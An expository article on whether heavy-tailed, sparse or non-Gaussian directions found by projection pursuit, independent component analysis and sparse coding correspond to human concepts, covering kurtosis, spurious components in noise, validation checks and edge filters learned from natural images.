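# Statistical signatures of meaning: do heavy-tailed, sparse directions in data match human concepts?

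## What the assumption says and how it is measured

Many data sets are tables of numbers. Each row is a data point, such as one banknote, one moment of sound or one word of text, and each column is a measured variable. A direction in such data, also called a projection, is a weighted sum of the columns. It gives one number for each data point, and a histogram shows how these numbers are distributed. For many directions, the histogram looks roughly like a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. For a few directions, the values may instead be near zero for almost all data points and very large for a handful, or they may fall into two separate clumps.

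Several families of methods search for these unusual directions. Statisticians developed projection pursuit in the 1970s. Independent component analysis came from signal processing, and sparse coding came from neuroscience. More recently, researchers have trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild a language model's internal activity from a few active units. People who use these methods usually hope that an unusual direction also corresponds to a human concept, such as a speaker's voice, a kind of forgery, or a topic of conversation.

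The assumption is that the directions whose values are distributed least like a bell curve (a Gaussian) are the ones people will recognise as meaningful. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) start from a version of this assumption for language models. They reason that many interpretable directions respond to only some tokens (words or pieces of words), and that such a selective direction should look less Gaussian than a random one.

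Four separate claims sit inside that sentence:

1. The causes people care about have non-Gaussian distributions.
2. Mixing several causes together produces something closer to Gaussian than the causes were.
3. The least Gaussian directions in the mixed data are therefore the causes themselves.
4. People can recognise those causes when they see them.

The claim about mixing can be proved if the causes are independent. The claim that the least Gaussian directions are the causes can also be proved, but only under a strict model of how the data arose; outside that model it is a guess. That causes are non-Gaussian and that people can recognise them are empirical assumptions, and either can fail without the other. A method can recover the true causes perfectly even when its user can't name any of them, and a user can also name a direction that corresponds to no cause.

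### Kurtosis, heavy tails and sparsity

The usual yardstick for the shape of a distribution is kurtosis. Take the values y along a direction, subtract their mean m, divide by their standard deviation σ, raise the result to the fourth power and average over the data points. A Gaussian variable gives exactly 3, whatever its mean and spread, so statisticians subtract 3 and call what remains the excess kurtosis:

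κ = E[((y − m)/σ)⁴] − 3

Here E means "the average of". The fourth power gives extreme values far more weight. A data point five standard deviations from the mean contributes 625 times as much to the average as a data point one standard deviation away.

In *Independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) call a distribution with positive excess kurtosis super-Gaussian, or heavy-tailed, and one with negative excess kurtosis sub-Gaussian. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, has an excess kurtosis of 3. A uniform distribution, in which every value within a range is equally likely, has an excess kurtosis of −1.2, and the lowest possible value for any distribution is −2.

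A variable is sparse if it is at or near zero for most data points and large for a few. Sparse variables tend to be heavy-tailed, and writers often treat the two words as synonyms. The simplest possible feature shows where they come apart. Let a feature be present (value 1) with probability p and absent (value 0) otherwise. Its variance is p(1−p), and its fourth moment about the mean is p(1−p)(1 − 3p(1−p)). Dividing the fourth moment by the squared variance and subtracting 3 gives

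κ = (1 − 6p(1−p)) / (p(1−p))

The table compares this with a direct measure of sparseness, 1 − E[r]²/E[r²], where r is the response. For a yes/no feature that is present with probability p, the measure equals 1 − p. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* applies it to simulated cells in the visual cortex.

| Share of data points with the feature | Excess kurtosis | Sparseness |
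|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 995 | 0.999 |
| 1% | 95 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 5.1 | 0.90 |
| 21% | about 0 | 0.79 |
| 50% | −2 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 95 | 0.01 |

A feature that is either present or absent has very high excess kurtosis if it appears in one data point out of a hundred. If it appears in about 21 out of a hundred, it has the same excess kurtosis as a Gaussian, even though a variable with only two values looks nothing like a bell curve. A feature that splits the data evenly has the lowest possible excess kurtosis. Many distinctions that people recognise at once, such as day and night or singular and plural, split data roughly evenly, so a search for heavy tails ranks them last.

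Most users of independent component analysis avoid part of this problem by taking the absolute value of kurtosis, so that −2 also counts as a strong signal. This still misses the features near 21% (and, by symmetry, near 79%). An index that includes skewness, the average third power of the standardised values, would catch them, because their skewness is about 1.4 in absolute value and a Gaussian's is zero. But Petrochilos and Comon note in *A zero-cumulant random variable and its applications* that most of the numerical algorithms use no statistics above the fourth order. Those algorithms therefore cannot distinguish a variable whose skewness and excess kurtosis are both zero from a Gaussian.

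The last row of the table shows the opposite error. A feature present 99% of the time is not sparse, but its excess kurtosis is 95, because kurtosis depends only on how rare the less common state is, not on whether that state is presence or absence.

Kurtosis also doesn't distinguish rare events from errors. If one data point in a thousand differs from the rest along some direction, and the rest all share the same value, the excess kurtosis is about 995, whether that point records a real event or a misplaced decimal point. Hyvärinen and Oja warn that a few observations in the tails, possibly erroneous ones, can determine the value of kurtosis, and they prefer measures based on negentropy. Entropy measures how unpredictable a variable is, and among all variables with the same variance, the Gaussian has the most. Negentropy is the difference between that maximum and the variable's own entropy,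 so it is zero for a Gaussian and positive for everything else. Computing it exactly requires the full density, so in practice analysts average a function that grows more slowly than the fourth power, often the logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine, and compare the result with the Gaussian value.

Before any of these searches, analysts usually whiten the data. They subtract the mean of each variable, then multiply by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix, after which every direction has variance 1 and any two perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. Whitening removes everything that means and covariances can describe, so the search can find only differences of shape. It also gives a direction that carried almost none of the original variance the same weight as the one that carried the most.

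### Projection pursuit, independent component analysis and sparse coding

Projection pursuit searches for the directions in data that score highest on a chosen index of interest. Jerome Friedman and John Tukey named the technique in 1974. They had observed that researchers using an interactive display tended to settle on views in which many points lay very close together while the data as a whole stayed spread out, so their index multiplied a measure of spread by a measure of local crowding. Jones and Sibson (1987) later showed in *What is Projection Pursuit?* that this index roughly measures how far the density of the projected data is from a parabola, although nobody had chosen that shape to represent an uninteresting view.

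Jones and Sibson therefore chose the Gaussian as their model of an uninteresting projection and looked for projections as far from it as possible. Huber independently made the same choice in *Projection Pursuit* (1985), a survey of the field. Stuetzle's encyclopedia entry, also titled *Projection Pursuit*, gives two reasons for it. The first is that means and covariances describe a Gaussian cloud completely, so there is nothing more to find in it. The second is that most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian under suitable conditions, as Persi Diaconis and David Freedman proved in 1984, so a non-Gaussian projection is exceptional.

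Stuetzle illustrates the benefit with two well-separated clusters in a plane. He adds eight variables of Gaussian noise and rotates the ten-dimensional result at random. None of the 45 scatterplots of pairs of variables shows the clusters. Principal component analysis, which picks the directions of greatest variance, also misses them, but a search for a non-Gaussian projection finds them.

Jones and Sibson concede that it is "not logically necessary" for departures from the Gaussian to be interesting, and some of the projections in their own worked example were of little help in interpreting the data. They make a similar point about principal component analysis, which assumes that large variation is also structured variation, which it often isn't. Projection pursuit makes a similar assumption about the shape of the distribution instead of its variance.

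The assumption is also broader than one about heavy tails, because two equal clusters, the kind of structure Friedman and Tukey built their index to find, produce negative excess kurtosis. *Fourth Moments and Independent Component Analysis* (2014) describes the use of kurtosis both as a sign of two clusters and as a general indicator of non-Gaussianity.

Independent component analysis (ICA) models data as weighted sums of hidden sources. In the standard example, two people talk in a room with two microphones, and each microphone records a sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on distance. In matrix form, this is written x = As, where x holds the recordings, A the unknown weights and s the hidden sources. The task is to recover s from x alone. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) defined the method as a search for the linear transformation that makes the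 components as statistically independent as possible. Two variables are independent if knowing one gives no information about the other. Principal component analysis only makes the components uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition.

What connects independence to shape is the central limit theorem: under certain conditions, a sum of independent variables tends towards a Gaussian as the number of terms grows. For kurtosis a short calculation makes the effect exact. Suppose the sources are independent with variance 1 and excess kurtoses κ₁ to κₙ, and a direction mixes them with weights z₁ to zₙ whose squares add up to 1. Then the direction has excess kurtosis

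κ = z₁⁴κ₁ + z₂⁴κ₂ + … + zₙ⁴κₙ

In an equal mixture of n sources, each weight is 1/√n, so its fourth power is 1/n². If the sources all have the same excess kurtosis, summing the n terms gives the mixture 1/n of that value. Ten Laplace sources, each with an excess kurtosis of 3, give a mixture with 0.3. A hundred yes/no features, each present 1% of the time and with an excess kurtosis of 95, give 0.95. Any direction that blends the sources is therefore closer to Gaussian than the sources are, and rotating until the departure from Gaussian is as large as possible recovers them.

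Hyvärinen and Oja use a tiny data set only to show that uncorrelated variables can be dependent, but it also illustrates the whole procedure. A pair of variables takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), each a quarter of the time. The two are uncorrelated but not independent, because whenever one is non-zero, the other must be zero. Each has an excess kurtosis of −1. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates, each of which takes just two values, plus or minus 0.71. All four combinations are equally likely, so the new coordinates are independent. Each has an excess kurtosis of −2. The original variables are equal mixtures of these two sources and have half their excess kurtosis, as the formula requires.

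The same four points show how a search for heavy tails can go wrong. The highest excess kurtosis of any direction in this data is −1, and the mixtures have it. Someone who maximised kurtosis, believing that meaningful causes are heavy-tailed, would find the two directions that mix the causes most instead of the causes themselves. ICA needs the absolute value of excess kurtosis, or another index that increases with departures from Gaussian on either side.

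Ranking directions by kurtosis can also place a mixture above a true source. Adding independent Gaussian noise of equal variance to a yes/no feature present 1% of the time gives a mixture with an excess kurtosis of 95/4, or about 24. A pure Laplace source in the same data has an excess kurtosis of 3. The mixture therefore scores about eight times higher, although only the Laplace direction is a source. A direction is identified as a source by a fall in kurtosis when it tilts slightly towards any other source, not by its rank.

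Hyvärinen and Oja give a general link between shape and independence using mutual information, which measures dependence of every kind. For directions that are uncorrelated and have variance 1, mutual information equals a constant minus the sum of their negentropies. Negentropy measures how far a distribution is from Gaussian, so making the directions as independent as possible means maximizing their total non-Gaussianity.

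Sparse coding puts the preference for heavy tails into the description of each data point. The method learns a dictionary of elements and writes each data point as a weighted sum of a few of them. A common version chooses the dictionary and the weights to minimise

(squared error of the reconstruction) + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the weights)

where λ sets the price of using an element. The penalty on absolute values is what one gets by assuming in advance that the weights follow a Laplace distribution, so here heavy tails are an input to the method. Finding them in the output is weak evidence about the world. Sparse coding also differs from basic ICA in allowing more dictionary elements than measured variables, and sparse autoencoders share this property.

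### What the identifiability theorem guarantees

Unlike projection pursuit, ICA has a theorem stating when its answer is right. Suppose that the sources are independent, the mixing is linear, and there are no more sources than measured variables. Then the data determine the mixing uniquely, except for the order, scale and sign of the sources, if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) starts from this form of the classical result.

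The restriction on Gaussian sources comes from geometry. After whitening, only a rotation remains to be found. Two independent Gaussian sources of equal variance form a round cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation, so the original axes can't be recovered from the data. If only one source is Gaussian, the axes of the others can be recovered, and the Gaussian source lies along the remaining direction.

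This guarantee requires no labels and no knowledge of what the sources are like. But it applies to the full distribution of the data, and any real sample is finite. With many dimensions and few data points, a search can find strongly non-Gaussian directions in pure noise. The guarantee also doesn't extend unchanged to cases where sources outnumber measured variables, for which Wang and Seigal derive a separate condition.

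Independence is the condition most likely to fail when the sources are supposed to be human concepts. "Dog" and "animal" cannot be independent features of a picture, because every dog is an animal. Rain and umbrellas are distinct concepts, but they tend to appear together. Many human concepts are nested or correlated like this, so a method that forces its components to be independent cannot match them all. Its components also need not be concepts, because a source in the theorem is anything that varies independently of the rest, including a loose cable.

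When the conditions fail, ICA software still returns as many components as the user asked for, and they look much like the ones it returns when the conditions hold. Hyvärinen and Oja state that if the ICA model does not hold, the output is a set of projection pursuit directions, along which the data's distribution has an unusual shape, with no further guarantee. Heavy tails can also arise without a rare cause, for example when the spread of a Gaussian variable changes from one data point to the next.

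### Over inputs, over time or over places

Calling a distribution "sparse" often leaves unclear what the distribution is over. *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons* distinguishes the two common choices in neuroscience, which are population sparseness (few neurons are active at any moment) and lifetime sparseness (each neuron responds to few stimuli). *Deep Gated Hebbian Predictive Coding* computes both with the same kurtosis formula. The formula measures how selective a neuron is when applied to that neuron's responses to all the stimuli, and how sparse the population's response is when applied to all the neurons' responses to one stimulus.

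Sparseness over neurons and sparseness over pictures can each occur without the other. If one of 100 neurons fires equally at every picture and the other 99 never fire, the distribution over neurons for any single picture has an excess kurtosis of 95, yet no neuron distinguishes one picture from another. If instead all 100 neurons fire together at the same 1% of pictures, each neuron is highly selective over pictures, but the response to any one picture doesn't vary over neurons.

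In real recordings, the same neurons tend to dominate the response to every stimulus. Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, built two model populations with the same excess kurtosis over neurons (1.705), one in which each stimulus activated a new random set of cells and one in which every stimulus activated the same cells. They then reanalysed recordings from seven areas of macaque cortex and measured how strongly the population's response to one stimulus correlated with its response to another. The correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.98, whereas studies of sparseness had generally assumed it was zero.

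Brain imaging involves a similar choice. A functional MRI scan is a table of voxels (the small blocks of tissue that the scanner measures) by moments in time. Spatial ICA looks for maps that are independent over voxels, while temporal ICA looks for time courses that are independent over moments. *Performance of Temporal and Spatial Independent Component Analysis* does temporal ICA by transposing the table. A component confined to a small patch of brain can be very heavy-tailed over voxels but light-tailed over time, if its activity rises and falls smoothly like a sine wave, which has an excess kurtosis of −1.5.

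In language models, kurtosis can also be measured over the vocabulary. Liu and Han measure how a direction's values are distributed over positions in a large body of text. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, search for directions without running any text through the model. They compute how strongly a single neuron's weights line up with each token in the vocabulary, then measure the kurtosis of those values. A heavy tail means that the weights line up with a few tokens far more strongly than with the rest, but it does not measure how often the neuron is active.

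### Four tests of "meaningful"

Much of the evidence for the assumption starts from directions already known to be meaningful and finds that they have high kurtosis. This doesn't show how often high-kurtosis directions are meaningful. Avrahamy and colleagues took neurons that earlier researchers had tied to single concepts and compared them with random neurons from the same layers. The median concept neuron had a higher vocabulary kurtosis than 90% of the random neurons in one model and 95% in another. Despite this clear difference, most high-kurtosis neurons could still have no known concept. For example, if a layer has 10,000 neurons and 20 of them are known concept neurons, about 10 of the 20 would lie above the 90th percentile, along with roughly 1,000 other neurons. Some of those others may encode concepts nobody has labelled yet, but the comparison cannot show how many.

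Avrahamy and colleagues did not rely on kurtosis alone either. Their method penalizes directions that move away from the neuron they came from, so that the search does not settle on arbitrary high-kurtosis directions. They also had to mask "glitch tokens", barely trained vocabulary entries whose extreme values otherwise drew the search towards them. FastICA, the standard ICA algorithm, performed at or below chance when they applied it to the same kind of weights.

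So a test of whether a direction is meaningful must not depend on the shape of the distribution. Researchers use four such tests, and some are much harder to pass than others.

The weakest test is whether a person can name the direction after looking at the data points where it is largest. People can find a theme in almost any short list, and someone who sees only the largest values learns little about the others. Liu and Han found that the more non-Gaussian directions in language models tend to need less surrounding text to become active, which makes them easier to explain from examples. People may therefore name high-kurtosis directions more often partly because the relevant patterns are short, and miss deeper directions that depend more on context.

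Predicting new cases is a harder test for a name. Avrahamy and colleagues gave each description to a language model, which wrote 40 texts that fitted it and 40 that did not. A description passed if the neuron responded significantly more strongly to the fitting texts. Between 46% and 71% passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 17% to 25% for a random baseline. A name can fail this test even when everyone who saw the original examples agreed on it. It can also pass while describing only part of what the direction responds to, because the test requires only a stronger response on average.

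It is even harder for a direction to match a category that someone defined independently, before seeing the direction. In Stuetzle's example of 100 genuine and 100 forged Swiss banknotes, with six measurements of each, ordinary principal component analysis separated the genuine notes from the forged ones, which could be checked against labels. Projection pursuit, run without the labels, suggested that the forgeries fall into two groups. Two forgers or two printing plates would be a natural explanation, but the data set doesn't record either, so the grouping remains a good hypothesis. The search for variance found the labeled category, whereas a search for heavy tails would rank such an even split last. Matching becomes a very strict test when the true sources are on record, as in an experiment that mixes known voices. When thousands of directions are compared with hundreds of categories,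 some will match by chance.

The strongest test is to change the direction and check whether the effect matches its name. If a direction in a language model is named for a topic, removing it should make the model worse at handling that topic and leave its other behavior unchanged. Avrahamy and colleagues subtract a direction from a neuron's weights and check whether the neuron stops responding to the matching inputs while still responding to the rest. Liu and Han remove components and check whether this harms a classifier for one concept more than classifiers for others. This kind of test can expose a direction that accompanies a concept but contributes nothing to what the system does. It requires a system that one can alter, so it can't be used on banknotes and is difficult to use on living brains.

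## Searching for structure in pure noise

A search for non-Gaussian directions always returns something, because some direction has to score highest. To judge whether a high score is meaningful, we can search data with no structure, in which each of n data points has d measured variables (its dimensions) and every entry is an independent draw from the same Gaussian. With unlimited data, every direction would have an excess kurtosis of zero, so anything the search finds in a finite sample is due to chance.

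### Most directions and the best direction

*Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1984) shows that most projections of high-dimensional data look roughly Gaussian if the data meet two conditions. As Meckes (2009) explains in *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit*, nearly all the data points must lie at about the same distance from the origin, and nearly all pairs must be close to perpendicular. The values along a randomly chosen direction then approach a bell curve as the numbers of points and dimensions grow, whatever structure the data contain. The corners of a high-dimensional cube centred on the origin meet both conditions, even though each variable takes only two values.

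Real structure is therefore invisible in most one-dimensional projections. Suppose data with 1,000 dimensions form two clusters, ten standard deviations apart along one direction. The cosine between a random direction and that one is typically about 1/√1000, or 0.03, in size, so the clusters are only about 0.3 standard deviations apart along the random direction, and a histogram would not show them. Meckes also proved that the expected number of random directions needed to find a clearly non-Gaussian one grows at least exponentially with the dimension, although the constants in the bound are too small to give useful counts for ordinary data sets.

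The theorem applies to directions chosen without looking at the data, so the rarity of non-Gaussian directions does not by itself make one found by searching the data informative. Projection pursuit and ICA search the data for the most extreme direction they can find, so it matters whether *all* directions look Gaussian, not just most.

### How the answer depends on the number of data points

Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, studied all the directions in Gaussian noise as the number of data points n and the number of dimensions d both grow. If n grows much faster than d, so that d/n shrinks to zero, the noise looks Gaussian along every direction, including the one a search would pick. If d grows much faster than n, the noise follows any given distribution along some direction, including distributions with two clusters, five clusters or a heavy tail.

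*A Computational Perspective on Projection Pursuit in High Dimensions* (Zhang, Ye and Wang, 2023) covers the range in between. When there are more dimensions than data points, any shape with a finite variance can still be found along some direction in the noise, but only up to a limited spread. At five dimensions per data point, every distribution with mean zero and a variance below 4 matches the noise along some direction, and no distribution with a variance above about 10.5 does. Kurtosis doesn't depend on spread, so this limit doesn't prevent a ranking by kurtosis from picking out directions that are only noise.

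When Gaussian noise has fewer dimensions than data points, only part of the sample can depart from a Gaussian along any direction. With two data points per dimension, for any distribution with mean zero and variance below 9, there is a direction along which 5% of the points follow that distribution and the other 95% stay Gaussian. If only 0.5% of the points follow the chosen distribution, its variance can be anything below 99. Placing those points at plus or minus 9.9 gives the whole mixture an excess kurtosis of about 20. Noise can therefore look like a rare, heavy-tailed feature when very few points depart from the Gaussian, but most points would have to depart for it to look like two equal clusters.

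Bickel and colleagues found one exception. If a direction may use only a few of the variables, few compared with the number of data points, then every projection of the noise looks Gaussian again. (The sparsity here is in the weights that define the direction, not in its values over the data points.)

For the case where d/n approaches a constant, Zhou and Montanari (2022), in *High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit*, added limits on how far any projection of noise can get from a Gaussian and how strongly it can concentrate on isolated values. They measured the distance from a Gaussian with the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how far values have to move to turn one distribution into another.

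Noise may contain non-Gaussian projections that no practical algorithm can find. Montanari and Zhou (2024), in *Which exceptional low-dimensional projections of a Gaussian point cloud can be found*, described a large set of such projections that a fast algorithm finds. Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, determined exactly which projections can be found by algorithms whose output changes smoothly with the data, a class that includes many gradient-based methods.

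If one ignores the signs of the values, the set of distributions that these algorithms can extract from noise consists of those that a certain kind of random walk can produce. The walk takes many tiny steps and ends in a Gaussian distribution if every step has the standard size. The algorithm may enlarge or shrink the steps depending on the path so far, but the mean squared departure from the standard size can be at most d/n. Huang and colleagues regard only projections outside this set as suggestive of real structure.

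### How one data point becomes a component

A data point's value along a direction is a weighted sum of its d coordinates, with adjustable weights. Once the mean is subtracted, the n values must sum to zero, so only n − 1 of them are free. In the extreme case, where d is at least n − 1, the weights can be chosen to produce any pattern of values that sums to zero, barring coincidences such as duplicate points.

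So some direction gives the value 1 at one data point and 0 at all the others. This is a yes/no feature present in one data point out of n, and the formula for such features gives an excess kurtosis of n²/(n − 1) − 6, or about n − 5. With 1,000 data points that is about 995, the highest excess kurtosis any set of 1,000 numbers can have. Each data point has its own such direction, so the search has 1,000 equally good but meaningless answers.

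When n points span n − 1 dimensions, whitening always moves them to the corners of the same regular figure, such as an equilateral triangle for three points or a regular tetrahedron for four. Whitened brain recordings and whitened dice rolls with the same number of points then differ only by a rotation. A search for the highest kurtosis reaches the same score on both, so the score can't be used to tell them apart.

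The same freedom produces false clusters. Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, proved that if n is even and the data include at least n − 1 dimensions of pure noise, some direction within the noise puts half of the data points at one value and half at another, which gives a sample excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value. For example, there are 92,378 ways to divide 20 patients into two groups of ten, and with 19 irrelevant measurements, each division appears as a perfect separation along some direction.

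Collecting more data points than dimensions weakens the effect, but slowly. In Gaussian noise with d dimensions, each data point lies about √d from the centre. Along a direction that points straight at one data point, that point has a value of about √d, while the others have ordinary Gaussian values. Its fourth power is about d², so with n data points it adds about d²/n to the average fourth power. With 1,000 dimensions and 100,000 data points, it adds about 10, and the direction has an excess kurtosis of almost 10.

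That example has a hundred data points per dimension, and the histogram looks Gaussian, in line with the result of Bickel and colleagues. One value in 100,000 doesn't change the histogram's shape, though it changes the kurtosis a great deal. The effect on kurtosis becomes negligible only when n is much larger than d², which in 1,000 dimensions means well over a million data points.

### Spikes and bumps

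If the data points are moments in time, a direction that singles out one of them appears as a flat signal with a single spike. In 1999, Hyvärinen, Särelä and Vigário described such artefacts of ICA as "spikes and bumps". Särelä and Vigário (2003), in *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA*, demonstrated both in artificial signals and in magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic field. Spikes appear when there are too few samples or considerable noise.

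Bumps appear in signals whose power falls off with frequency roughly as 1/f. Slow fluctuations dominate such signals, so neighbouring moments have nearly the same values. If the projection onto a direction is large at one moment, it is also large at neighbouring moments, and the spike widens into a smooth bump. Sampling more often doesn't help much, because the extra samples nearly repeat the old ones. Särelä and Vigário consider bumps the more severe problem and argue that it has no solution within the strict ICA model. A bump in a brain recording looks much like a real burst of activity, so someone inspecting the components could easily label it as one.

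Särelä and Vigário suggest making the estimation more robust or adding assumptions about the data. Analysts also often reduce the number of dimensions they search by running ICA on only the leading principal components. Grozavescu and Girolami give some support for this. If analysts know which subspace contains the signal, and the signal has negative excess kurtosis, restricting the search to that subspace removes the false minima in the noise and keeps the true one. But if they have to estimate the subspace from variances, an irrelevant direction with a larger variance can take the signal's place.

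### How many data points a real direction needs

Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, hid one real direction in Gaussian noise and asked how much data an algorithm needs to find it. Each data point's value along that direction was +1 or −1 at random, plus some noise. They then whitened the data, so principal component analysis could not help. The table shows how the required number of data points grows with the dimension d. It ignores constant factors, so the last two columns illustrate the growth and are not recommended sample sizes.

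| Method | Growth | d = 100 | d = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, which takes exponentially long | d | 100 | 1,000 |
| Best fast algorithms | d² | 10,000 | 1 million |
| Stochastic gradient descent with a smoothed objective | d² | 10,000 | 1 million |
| FastICA from a random start | d⁴ | 100 million | 1 trillion |

With d² data points, FastICA did no better than a random guess, and its estimate overlapped with the hidden direction by about 1/√d. With slightly more than d³ it improved slowly and erratically, and with d⁴ it found the direction within a few steps. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which makes a small adjustment after each data point, needed less data than FastICA. Smoothing its objective reduces the requirement to d², but the smoothing has to suit the data. FastICA can also do better from a good starting point, and Ricci and colleagues note that Auddy and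 Yuan had already devised one that gives it the best rate a fast algorithm can reach.

Real data can be much easier to search. On small patches of photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, FastICA failed to find a non-Gaussian direction when the number of patches was proportional to d, but it found one with about d² patches. Ricci and colleagues attribute this to how strongly non-Gaussian photographs are. Signal strength also matters in Grozavescu and Girolami's analysis. They show that a sufficient number of data points grows, to leading order, as the number of dimensions searched divided by the square of the excess kurtosis. By that rule, a direction with an excess kurtosis of −0.5 needs 16 times as much data as one with −2.

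Mukherjee, Mukherjee and Ghoshdastidar (2023), in *Wasserstein Projection Pursuit of Non-Gaussian Signals*, proved the more encouraging result that if d/n is small enough, a direction that is far from Gaussian in the sample, as measured by Wasserstein distance, is also far from Gaussian in the underlying distribution. They leave open how to find such directions efficiently. They also assume that tails fall off at least as fast as those of some Gaussian. This excludes even a Laplace source, so the guarantee doesn't cover many of the heavy-tailed directions that users hope to find.

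### Checking a direction against chance

The most direct check is to compute the chosen direction's excess kurtosis on data not used to choose it. If the data are pure noise and the high score came from one data point, the kurtosis falls to about zero, because fresh noise is Gaussian along any direction fixed in advance. For recordings over time, the held-out data should be a separate stretch. Moments picked at random would closely resemble neighboring moments used in the search, so a spurious bump would pass the test.

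Held-out data can't reveal a direction that the search missed. In Grozavescu and Girolami's experiments, a validation set of 800 points sometimes made a false direction look better than the true one. A set of 12,800 ranked the two correctly, but the search had never proposed the true direction, so the better ranking didn't help. Rare features can also fail the test by chance. A feature present in one data point out of 1,000 has a 37% chance of not occurring in 1,000 new ones.

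A second check repeats the whole search on artificial Gaussian data with the same number of points, the same variables and the same covariances. For recordings over time, the artificial data should also have the same frequency spectrum, or they will not produce bumps. The best score from the real data must beat the best score from the noise. Comparing the real score with those of random directions is far too lenient. With 1,000 data points in 500 dimensions of pure noise, a random direction has a sample excess kurtosis within a few tenths of zero, while a direction aimed at a single data point has one of about 110. Even if the real score beats the noise score by a wide margin, this shows only that the real data are not Gaussian, which could be due to a single recording error.

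Repeating the fit shows whether a component depends on chance in one run or one sample. Running ICA from many random starts exposes directions that the algorithm finds only occasionally, but an extreme data point can lead every run to the same direction. Resampling the data points with replacement is a stricter test, because any given point is missing from more than a third of the resamples. Hyvärinen (2011), in *Testing in unsupervised learning (ICA, really), with applications to brain imaging*, observed that ICA theory had dealt almost exclusively with estimation, and proposed testing whether components are consistent across separate data sets. A chance feature of one person's brain recording is unlikely to appear in another's, but eye blinks and electrical hum will appear in both.

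## Natural images and cells in the visual cortex

Photographs of natural scenes pass these checks easily. Their heavy tails reappear in new pictures, and two research groups using different algorithms found much the same directions. Those directions also resemble the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to, which biologists had already found with electrodes. This resemblance made natural images the best-known success of the assumption.

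David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. They found that some neurons, known as simple cells, respond to a bar or an edge at a particular place and angle. A neuron's receptive field is the pattern of light and dark that drives it. The receptive fields of simple cells are localised (each covers a small part of the view), oriented, and selective for a certain fineness of detail.

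Principal component analysis doesn't reproduce the receptive fields of simple cells. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field showed that its components spread across the whole image patch. Random noise with the same frequency spectrum as the photographs gives components that look identical, so variances and correlations alone cannot explain simple cells.

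### Learning edges from photographs

Olshausen and Field tested whether a preference for sparseness would do better. They described each patch I as a weighted sum of dictionary elements φᵢ with weights aᵢ, and chose both to minimise

Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

This is the usual sparse coding objective with a more general penalty, S, in place of the absolute value, and σ is a fixed scale. The total penalty is lower for a few large weights than for many small ones with the same sum of squares. With S(x) = log(1 + x²), for example, two weights of 1 have a total penalty of 1.39, while a single weight of 1.41 has a penalty of 1.10. Two other penalties gave similar results.

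The data were 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of nature in the American Northwest. Olshausen and Field first filtered the photographs to even out the strengths of coarse and fine detail and to remove the finest detail. The 192 dictionary elements began as random noise. For each patch, the algorithm held the elements fixed and adjusted the weights until the objective function almost stopped falling. After every 100 patches, it changed the elements slightly to reduce the remaining error. The dictionary stabilized after about 400,000 patches.

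Nearly all the learned elements were localised, oriented and selective for a certain fineness of detail. On average they were 1.3 times as long as they were wide (about 2 for simple cells) and responded to a range of 1.1 octaves of spatial frequency (about 1.5 for simple cells). Training raised the kurtosis of the weights from 7, with a random dictionary, to 20. The starting value was already high because the penalty pushes weights towards zero whatever the dictionary contains, so only the increase reflects a fit between the elements and the photographs.

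Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, reached a similar result with independent component analysis. Their algorithm passes each filter's output through an S-shaped curve and adjusts the filters to maximise the joint entropy of the transformed outputs. Joint entropy is highest when each transformed output is spread evenly over its range and none helps to predict another. Using this curve amounts to assuming that the sources are heavy-tailed, and Bell and Sejnowski note that an algorithm without this assumption would also find a few sub-Gaussian components in images.

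Bell and Sejnowski trained 144 filters on 17,595 patches, each 12 by 12 pixels, from four pictures of trees, leaves and similar scenes. Most of the filters were localised and oriented. Their outputs had an average excess kurtosis of 10.04, compared with 3.74 for principal components and 4.5 for symmetric whitening, in which each filter centres on a single pixel. When they ran the algorithm on Olshausen's filtered photographs, the elements looked much like those of Olshausen and Field. The match with the cortex was looser on their own images, because most of the filters responded to very fine detail, whereas simple cells cover several octaves of spatial frequency.

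Hubel and Wiesel had described simple cells long before anyone ran these algorithms, so the filters match an independently defined category. But that category is a type of neuron, and neurons early in vision don't respond to what people would call concepts. A filter for edges at 40 degrees gives large values for the side of a leaf, a shadow on a wall and somebody's jaw. Bell and Sejnowski call edges the first level of invariance in images. Recognising an object also requires tolerance to shifts, rotations and changes of size and lighting, which they expected to require nonlinear methods. A patch 12 pixels wide also rarely contains a whole object.

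### Baddeley's objection

In 1996 Roland Baddeley argued that a filter can have heavy-tailed outputs without responding to any interesting structure. Most of the filters discussed here have positive and negative weights that cancel, so a uniform patch of any brightness gives zero. Natural images vary greatly in local contrast. Such filters give values near zero on a patch of clear sky, which is almost uniform, and large values of either sign on a patch of branches. A histogram of any such filter's outputs over both kinds of patch therefore has a tall peak and long tails. Baddeley found that this variation in contrast was enough to predict the distribution of the outputs well, including their kurtosis.

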